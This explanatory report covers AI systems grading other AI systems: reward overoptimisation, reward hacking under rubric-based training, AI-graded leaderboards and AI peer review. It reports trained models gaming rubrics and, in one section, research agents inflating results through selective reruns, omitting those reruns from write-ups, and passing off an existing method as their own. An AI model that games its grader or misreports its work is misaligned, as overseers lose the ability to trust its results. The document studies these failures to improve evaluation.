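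The best of four draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Grades are more spread out than quality because they include the error, and their standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, times as large. The winning grade is therefore 1.03 × 1.41 = 1.46 standard deviations of quality above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that is real:

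$$\text{gain in quality} = \text{gain in grade} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}.$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the chosen draft is only 0.73 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.03 for a draft chosen by a perfect grader. Selection is still worthwhile, and more drafts would help further, but the winning grade overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

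The outcome is much worse if the errors are systematic. Suppose 1% of reports are attractive but seriously wrong, and a grader always gives these the top grade but grades all other reports correctly. An agreement study with 400 reports would include about four of the flawed ones, so the grader would look excellent.

| Drafts to choose from | Unrelated errors: gain in grade | Unrelated errors: gain in quality | Systematic error: chance of choosing a faulty report |
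|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | Over 99% |

Unlike selection, which can only pick from what an AI system already writes, training changes what the system writes. If each round of training doubled the odds of the faulty kind of report, its share would grow from 1% to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Unrelated grading errors don't build up like this, because no writing habit reliably triggers them.

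### When more optimisation lowers quality

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this effect when most AI graders were still scoring models trained on comparisons. Human verdicts were too expensive, so they used a large scoring model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller scoring models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller scoring models and used the large one to measure the "true" quality of its answers.

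The small graders' scores kept rising, but the true score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues found that for selecting the best of $n$ drafts, the change in the true score is close to

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection moves the output from what the system would normally write. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the grader's errors take over. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the best of 4 drafts gains 0.64. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 drafts, then falls to 0.66 with 60,000, so all that extra selection achieves almost nothing. The team chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts before testing it on 60,000.

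Independent, normally distributed grading errors cannot alone explain a fall in the true score, because with only those errors it would keep rising. Larger graders and more training comparisons led to higher true scores. Penalising the language model for drifting from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

The experiment used GPT-3-era models, and the "true" score came from another model, so it shows what happens when one grader imperfectly imitates another. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a scoring model.

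### Training on rubric grades

Rubrics might be harder to exploit than a single opaque score because each criterion specifies what an answer must contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded 16 attempts at each question.

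The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain marks out of ten. But GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on HealthBench, where it applied physicians' criteria, so the same errors could have inflated the scores in both. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a cleaner check, and the gain there was much smaller, at 7%.

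Much of the benefit seems to have come from the reference answers. In a second experiment, a model trained on plain marks scored 23.9% on HealthBench. The score rose to 31.7% when the grader was given a reference answer, and to 35.9% when rubrics written from reference answers replaced the marks. About two-thirds of the 12-point gain therefore did not require a rubric.

Rubrics are also useful in training because they give partial credit. When all eight attempts at a task get a failing grade, none is above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail in 0.9⁸, or 43%, of groups. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined a rubric grade with an automatic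 measure of whether the search found the answer. Attempts in the same group received different scores in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass/fail reward. The trained model did up to 6% better at getting the right passages into the top three results. That improvement doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, but rewriting a search query is a much smaller task than most professional work.

The best evidence from human experts comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers and trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans of up to 750 words. The grader was a copy of the model from before this training, which could see the rubric and had to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it.

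Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2. The average score was 7.9 out of 10 for the trained model's plans, up from 7.3 for the original's.

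So a model can improve by learning from grades given by an earlier version of itself. But the experts also found the trained model's plans less feasible, preferring them on that criterion only 36% of the time. The grader used in training had recorded an improvement in cost and effort efficiency, while a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, had recorded a decline, which was closer to the experts' judgment.

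### When the training grader and a better one disagree

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how a grader's errors change during training. "Reward hacking" means raising the training score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but did not affect the training.

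Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. Every 25 training steps (a step is one round of attempts, grades and adjustments), the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly started to mark as met. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science over the course of training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend.

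An agreement study would have produced the 83% figure, but it could not have shown that most of the apparent progress late in training was false. Similarly, the 7.1% false-pass rate of MKA's grader was measured on deliverables from systems that, as far as anyone has reported, had not trained on that grader's verdicts. A developer who used the grader for training would need to measure the rate again on the trained system's work.

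Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a decline. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore had the grader in each training run give a bonus to answers with one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a particular layout or self-praise. Training Qwen3-4B without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training it with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1.

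Six of the eight planted biases led to reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when the irrelevant feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training reinforced the two together. The researchers suspect that the other two runs showed no reward hacking because the model produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. A short training run without reward hacking therefore doesn't prove that a grader is safe to train against for longer.

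A better grader can't fix a rubric that has the wrong criteria. Mahmoud's panel preferred the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B for 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it judged without them. On 7-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same conflict between two sets of medical criteria. Training Qwen3-4B raised its score on HealthBench's detailed, case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so the difference came from the criteria, not the grader.

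In both studies, AI models rather than physicians judged the trained systems' answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two rubric-free AI judges. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and the other in 1%, which is a reason to be wary of such judges. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained model in dialogue and creative writing, so training on rubric grades doesn't always make answers worse.

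### What the trained models came to do

The most visible change was length. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote four times as much after training. When told only that a baby had a fever, it replied with more than 10,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that advice to seek care not be buried in text.

Rubrics encourage this because they mostly list things to include. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90% of the weight went to the presence of facts, warnings or formatting, and less than 9% to checking that claims were true or that something harmful was absent. A longer answer is more likely to meet the first kind of criterion. It is also more likely to include a false claim, but usually no criterion penalises that.

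Trained models also mentioned a required topic without making the required point, or met only half of a two-part requirement. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a trained model's answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the grader could still give them high marks.

Answers can get shorter as their grades rise. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), which used an average of seven expert-curated criteria per request, the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the typical answer became a third shorter. *Autorubric* measured this gain on the same 81 requests it used to choose the best version of the model, so the gain may be overstated.

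### Remedies and how well they work

The most obvious remedy is a better grader. When Mahmoud's team replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the fall in overall quality, as rated by judges without a rubric, shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The trained models still did worse than the originals. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

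Developers could also retrain the grader during the run, using expert verdicts on the system's latest work. This would target the new errors, but the main experiments here kept the grader fixed, so they don't show how much retraining would help.

A stricter grading procedure can help if the grader gives credit for content that isn't in the response. *OPD Before RL* has the grader quote the text that meets each criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that a reader should be able to answer only if the response supplies the required facts.

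Changing how the criteria add up makes it harder for minor points to offset a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* removed the most important recommendation from medical answers, and the ordinary rubric score fell by less than one point out of 100. The paper then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. The full method, which also cancels a group's points for specified failures, raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Making the answers 42% shorter, by contrast, had almost no effect.

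Another approach is to vary the rubric during training. *AMARIS* (2026) revises rubrics, for instance by adding harder criteria when scores stop rising, but keeps a core set unchanged. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured an effect from a simpler method. They ignored a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that a shortcut aimed at one criterion would not always raise the score.

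They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade separate test questions every 20 steps. With the full rubric, GPT-4o-mini's score for the medical answers climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. These are Claude's scores with and without the remedy:

| Training | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
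| Medicine, about half the criteria ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria ignored | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Ignoring criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In the science runs, it added 7 points late in training, whereas stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have added 17. The peak is slightly overstated because it is the best of many measurements, but the difference is large. In the medical runs, ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none.

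To stop training at the right time, developers need a second grader that plays no part in it. Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive for grading every attempt but affordable for occasional checks. Goel and colleagues also used a second grader, Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores stopped following the training grader's around step 120. They used the model from step 100, the version experts preferred. On individual samples, the majority vote of three strong AI models had a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.30 with the experts' consensus. AI grades can therefore be unreliable case by case and still help to show when training has gone too far.

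A held-back grader will miss any error it shares with the training grader. Mahmoud's team also tested a warning signal that needs no second grader. It measures how closely the answers a model writes without seeing the rubric resemble those it writes with the rubric in view. Within each run, the signal had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of when the scores peaked. However, a model can match its rubric perfectly and still give bad answers if the rubric is wrong.

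Experts can catch that kind of error, and checking the rubrics takes much less of their time than grading every attempt. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that training with physician-corrected rubrics produced better medical models than training with the uncorrected drafts. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 query rewrites and explain their verdicts, then turned the explanations into four criteria. Before training, they compared the model grader's verdicts with held-out expert verdicts. Revising rubrics automatically can also help. Models trained on *Rubricon*'s refined rubrics scored higher on held-out criteria from physicians than models trained on a rival method's rubrics, and they still scored higher when two other AI models did the grading.

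Checks made before training cannot reveal what a model will learn to exploit, so experts have to examine its work during training. Because of the cost, Goel and colleagues ran their human study only once, at the end, and used a stronger AI grader until then. They point out that developers of the most capable models would need human experts at the earlier stages too, since no stronger AI grader exists.

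### Long professional tasks

Most of these experiments used small open models that wrote a single text answer. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to professional work. They built 4,000 office tasks from real files found on the web. The tasks averaged 2.5 attachments and 15 rubric criteria. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 3,000 of the tasks. They then trained it on the other 1,000, using another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, to grade the spreadsheets, documents and slides it produced.

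On GDPval's public tasks, the model's rubric score rose from 32.4% to 45.3% after imitation and to 51.0% after training on grades. Training on grades therefore produced less than a third of the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the final grading, which guards against errors specific to the training grader, but not against errors both graders share or gaps in the rubrics. The model also improved from 2.2% to 14.8% on OfficeQA, a test of reading and reasoning over office documents, so it probably learned more than how to make files look better.

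Neither result shows whether a professional would prefer the trained model's deliverables. Pan and colleagues report fewer cases in which a model submitted a plausible-looking file before finishing the work, but a long task has more places where a weakness can go unnoticed. For example, if neither the training grader nor the held-back one checks the growth rate in a financial model, both scores could rise while the work gets worse.

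A direct test would be to save the model at the start, middle and end of training and have experts compare the deliverables blind. At GDPval's 109 minutes per comparison, 100 comparisons of start against middle and 100 of middle against end would take about 360 hours, about 60% more than the 225 hours in Goel's study. Each result would have a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a preference as strong as the 70% that Goel's team found, but too large to detect a slow decline.

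## Where AI already grades AI in practice

Grades from AI models already determine positions on public leaderboards, contribute to an AI developer's estimate of its own progress, and appear alongside human reviews at scientific conferences. The people running these evaluations can't have experts grade everything. The evaluations differ mainly in who checks the AI's grades and how many they check.

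Artificial Analysis and Google DeepMind publish rankings based on grades given by AI models. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, includes Claude's own estimate of how much of the company's research Claude leads. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October, asks AI agents to carry out a research project and write up the results. Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, used AI models as both authors and reviewers.

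| Arrangement | Who sets the task | Who does it | Who grades it | Who checks the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professionals, through OpenAI's GDPval | AI systems | One of three AI models for each comparison | Models from three companies share the grading |
| MKA | Professionals | AI systems | GPT-6 Luna | Three experts per deliverable, on 50 tasks |
| Anthropic's estimate | Anthropic | Staff and Claude | Claude | Outside evaluators, planned |
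| InnovationEval | Epoch AI | AI agents | The agents, in their write-ups | Epoch's researchers, for every result |
| Agents4Science | AI authors and human co-authors | The same authors | Three AI models | Human experts, for the top-rated papers |

### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA is the version of GDPval in which AI models replace the expert graders. Each AI system attempts all 220 public tasks once. A grader then receives the request, the reference files and two systems' deliverables, randomly labelled A and B, and picks the better response to the task. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company first spreads the comparisons evenly, then focuses on systems with similar ratings, because the result is mostly predictable when ratings are far apart.

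*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was the only grader in the first version, where GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points to Claude Opus 4.5's 1399. With a 29-point lead, GPT-5.2 would be expected to win about 54% of head-to-head comparisons, so the grader's slight preference for one system's layout could have decided which came first.

According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced the single grader with a rotating panel of three on 15 June 2026. In the current version, 2.1, the graders are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

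The three graders take turns instead of voting, so the others can't overrule a biased verdict. If Claude Opus 5 added 12 points to the win rate of Claude models in the comparisons it graded, and the other two graders were fair, Claude's overall win rate would rise by 4 points. If all three graders favoured their own families equally, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each get the same advantage, and companies with no model on the panel, such as Meta and DeepSeek, would get none. Gemini 3.8 Flash grades all comparisons that involve audio or video, so the other graders can't offset any bias it has there.

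The June version also set the human professionals' deliverables at about 1000 on its scale. Claude Opus 5's score of 1861 implies that graders would prefer its work to a professional's in more than 99% of comparisons. Experts would be unlikely to favor it that consistently, since GDPval's experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. AI graders may be biased against human work. The Bradley–Terry formula may also be exaggerating the gap, because the top systems are mostly compared with each other, so their distance from the human deliverables depends on a long chain of comparisons with intermediate systems. The score is therefore better evidence of how the AI systems rank against each other than of how far they lead people.

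Version 2.1 fixes the scale differently, by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. It also allows for unreliable graders by using a variant of the Bradley–Terry model called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, a grader follows the ordinary formula with probability $\eta$ and reverses the verdict otherwise:

$$P(\text{grader picks } i) = \eta\,\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j} + (1-\eta)\,\frac{p_j}{p_i+p_j}.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.9 and system $i$ deserves to win 80% of the time, the grader will pick it in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. Working backwards from 74% recovers the 80%, so random mistakes no longer make the systems look closer than they are. Artificial Analysis has another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, for which it estimates $\eta$ from the AI graders' own past verdicts. If all the graders prefer longer reports, their verdicts will be very consistent, and this shared bias will inflate the estimate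 of their reliability.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy on tasks that have correct answers. This counts against the suspicion that comparisons mostly reward style. It is less clear whether the finding carries over to a marketing plan or a care plan, because a grader can't use correctness to choose between two defensible plans.

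### What the graders on other leaderboards can see

GDPval-AA no longer counts towards Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index instead. Its 91 tasks come from simulated business projects that last several weeks and include thousands of files. The same three models compare the deliverables for quality of analysis and presentation, and three slightly older models grade them against rubrics.

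The rubric graders see the deliverable but not the outside sources it cites. They are instructed to judge whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, and not to fail an item merely because they can't open a source. This is fair to honest work, but a citation that meets those criteria would pass even if the source doesn't support the claim.

A legal benchmark on the same site deals with part of this problem. Harvey, the legal AI company, ran studies in which human experts said that invented facts often decided which of two otherwise thorough answers they preferred. Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey to add a separate check for them. The first stage lists statements that seem to contradict or go beyond the case documents, and the second re-examines each one and drops any that were flagged on weak grounds. If even one serious invention remains, the task scores zero, however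 many rubric criteria the deliverable meets. The check doesn't cover citations to case law or statutes, so it won't catch a memo that relies on a precedent that doesn't exist. Even so, this is a good use of scarce expert time, because a finding about what experts care about now affects the grade on every task.

On this legal benchmark, all three graders judge every criterion, and the score averages their verdicts. Artificial Analysis tested the graders for self-preference and found minimal bias. That finding may not apply to GDPval-AA, which uses different models and a format in which self-preference tends to be stronger.

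### How MKA decides which criteria are hard

Singh and colleagues used model verdicts to sort MKA's criteria as well as to grade the deliverables. They ran four older models (two Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) three times each and classed a criterion as routine if each model met it in at least two runs. This made 6,396 criteria routine and 7,888 hard. The benchmark's headline result is the score on the hard criteria.

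Twelve runs over 14,284 criteria take up to about 171,000 verdicts, which helps explain why a model did the grading. The researchers acknowledge that when the grader wrongly fails good work, an easy criterion can end up in the hard group. Random errors would rarely do this. At its false-fail rate of 2.1%, the grader would wrongly fail a given model at least twice in three runs about 0.13% of the time, and the chance of this happening to at least one of the four models is about 0.5%.

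Recurring errors are a bigger problem. If the grader always fails a certain kind of working dashboard because it reads the code without running it, the criterion will count as hard, and every later system that builds that kind of dashboard will fail it too. If all of the grader's false fails were like this, the hard group would include about 140 easy criteria by mistake, nearly 2% of its total. The benchmark would then appear to have room for improvement that no AI system could achieve.

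False passes have the opposite effect. If the grader accepts the same wrong figure from all four older models, the criterion counts as routine. Current systems score above 95% on routine criteria, so nobody has much reason to check it again.

Sorting by model performance can also raise or lower particular companies' scores. Two of the four older models are Gemini models, so the hard group will include items that only they got wrong. If Google's newer models share those weaknesses, the sorting makes Google's own system look slightly worse on the headline score.

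On the hard criteria, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 points behind to 5.5 ahead. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were chosen but not for variation in the grading, because GPT-6 Luna graded each deliverable only once.

AI systems can also easily end up helping to make the tests they take. Singh and colleagues thank two Gemini models, including Gemini Carbon, for help with designing the benchmark, analysing the results and writing the paper, and Gemini 4 Carbon is one of the four systems ranked. There was probably little opportunity for favouritism, because human professionals wrote the tasks and rubrics, an OpenAI model did the grading, and Artificial Analysis runs the public leaderboard.

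### Claude's estimate of Claude's share of the research

Public benchmarks can show what a model can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies. That evidence is scattered across the daily work of the whole staff, so having a model read it is the obvious way to cover it all.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude researched how each kind of task is done and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude grader then placed each kind on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Work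 counts as "led" by AI when the AI completes most of it from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

By these figures, roughly two-thirds of the work falls in the category just below "led", so the 26% is sensitive to how strictly the grader separates the two categories. If the grader wrongly rated as "led" one in ten of the tasks that belong in the lower category, the true share would be about 19%.

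If the same procedure produced the February and August figures, the grader wrongly promoted at most 1% of all the work in February, so much of the rise is probably real. But less of the work may have been near the line then, so the grader could have made this mistake rarely in February and often in August.

Using a separate Claude for the rating guards against random mistakes in the research stage but does less about errors in the records themselves. If an engineer wrote that Claude ran an experiment but didn't mention the afternoon spent fixing it, both stages would overrate Claude's part. People who did the work would know more accurately what Claude contributed, so Anthropic could ask the staff responsible for 100 of the 378 most detailed categories to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. This would take each person a few hours at most.

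Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, and to let them monitor measures like this one. A first attempt at outside scrutiny shows that this can be difficult. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

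Outside reviewers can reach a different conclusion from the same material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That disagreement was about a risk assessment and doesn't test the 26%, but two copies of the same model are unlikely to disagree in this way.

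Anthropic also uses automated judgement to supervise its AI agents. IT之家 reports that one system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. This makes sense for catching serious incidents, but people would also need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to find out what the monitors miss.

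### Agents that report their own success

Epoch AI checked every result by hand when it asked AI agents to do research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a new way to train a language model further and beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent human-written paper that the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. Each agent got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised AI chips and no internet access.

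The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had come out by the time Epoch finished the report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so Epoch expected the task to be easier for them.

| Agent | What its write-up presented | What Epoch found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A new method with better results | Mostly existing methods, with 15% of SDPO's gain after allowing for slower training |
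| Claude Fable 5 | A new method with better results | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its own method, with no mention of SDPO | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One substantive change as the main novelty | The change contributed little to the score |

Sol and Fable 5 inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, some of which scored higher by luck. The best of ten identical runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is one point, picking the best of ten therefore produces an average "improvement" of about 1.5 points, even when the method does nothing. Both agents recognised this in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns in its write-up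 at all.

Owen and Bye say the behaviour might be deliberate cheating, genuine confusion or simple incoherence. The write-ups contained few outright falsehoods, but they described the methods in detail without saying that the methods were old, unhelpful or both. A model grader that checked each stated claim against the reported numbers could pass nearly all of them. To see what was wrong, it would need the logs of every training run and knowledge of the earlier literature.

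This experiment was small, with one research problem and only a few agents, but it shows that a plausible research report can take nearly as much expertise to check as to write. People have to do that checking, so an organisation gains less by delegating the research.

### Capabilities that are harder to measure

METR has long rated AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. This works best when software can check the result. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that the model could complete tasks that take people "at least" 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without writing new tasks.

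*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

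Two of the new tasks bear directly on whether AI can take over grading. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result rules out good model graders in other fields, because philosophy is very different from accounting and METR's staff are demanding judges of evaluations. But as AI systems become too capable for tests that software can score, evaluators need more judgement, the area where models have improved least.

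### AI reviews of scientific papers

Peer review resembles other expert grading. A few specialists read and score a long piece of work, often disagreeing, and a conference uses their scores to decide whether to accept it. Submissions have grown faster than the supply of reviewers, so conferences have a practical reason to try AI.

Agents4Science, a conference run by organisers based at Stanford, went furthest. It required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. Three AI models reviewed the submissions, human experts then assessed the highest-rated papers, and the conference accepted 48. Because the experts concentrated on the highest-rated papers, they could identify those the AI reviewers had overrated but were much less likely to find good papers the AI reviewers had rejected. Having the experts also read a few dozen of the rejected papers would have tested the AI reviewers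 more fairly.

In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers overrate flawed papers. They had an AI system write convincing papers with unsound or fabricated results, then gave these to AI reviewers. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. Finding a fault is a separate skill from giving it enough weight, and a conference that looked only at the scores would have missed the concerns the reviewers raised.

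AAAI-26, a large AI conference held in January 2026, used AI more cautiously. Each of about 23,000 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, and people made all the decisions. In the organisers' survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several qualities, including technical accuracy. This supports using AI reviews as advice, but it is weaker evidence that AI could choose the papers, since people can find a review helpful and still disagree with the verdict it would imply.

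The organisers of ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, had AI comment on the human reviews instead. In a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews, the AI flagged vague or mistaken remarks before the papers' authors saw the reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Reviewers could ignore the comments, so bad ones did little harm.

### Experts who use AI to grade

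All the checks described so far assume that human grades come from humans, and the best evidence that this isn't always true comes from peer review. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that reviewers used AI to help write at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024. When they compared an AI-assisted review with an unassisted review of the same paper, the assisted one gave the higher score 53.4% of the time. For papers near the borderline, receiving an AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by 4.9 percentage points. AI may not have caused the whole difference, since reviewers who use it may be more generous anyway, but borderline papers were affected either way.

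The use of AI to write peer reviews appears to have spread. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that AI had fully written about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and this estimate uses a different method and definition from the earlier one, so the two don't give an exact rate of growth.

People hired to grade professional work have different incentives from conference reviewers, who are unpaid volunteers. Graders may be paid by the task, which rewards speed. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used AI. This shows that people paid for human work may still use AI, but the estimate can't be applied to the professionals who graded GDPval or MKA, because the crowd workers were not experts and were writing, not grading.

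If some experts copied an AI's verdicts, agreement studies would overstate how often model graders agree with experts. Suppose a model grader agrees with experts' own verdicts on 60% of comparisons, but 20% of the "expert" verdicts come from that same model. The measured agreement would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. A developer who trained a new grader on these verdicts would unknowingly be training it partly on an older model's opinions.

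Asking experts to write down their reasons helps only a little, since AI can write reasons too. Supervised sessions on computers without AI tools would be a stronger safeguard for the few hundred verdicts that developers use to validate a grader. Developers could also include some deliverables with flaws that common AI models are known to miss, and see which experts miss them too.

### Whether standards are drifting

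Researchers have observed AI-assisted reviewers giving higher scores, AI reviewers accepting unsound papers and agents exaggerating their results. A further fear is that standards will move away from human judgement as each generation of models learns from grades given by the one before. This has not been shown in deployed systems, but the conditions for it exist. Developers use model grades in training, newer models replace graders every few months, and some of the expert verdicts meant to keep graders accurate may come from AI. How quickly accuracy would fall depends on whether the same errors recur from one generation to the next.

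Changes in published scores can't settle the question, because the graders and scales also change, as GDPval-AA's did in June 2026. Close agreement between a new grader and its predecessor can't settle it either.

A proper test would begin with a fixed set of deliverables that experts had graded under supervision. Every new grader would grade the same set before anyone relied on that grader, and evaluators would look for errors that grow in one direction from one grader to the next, such as increasing tolerance of long reports. The set would have to stay private so that developers couldn't train on it. Experts would also need to grade some recent work each year, since a grader could stay accurate on the flaws of 2026 but miss the ones that newer systems produce.
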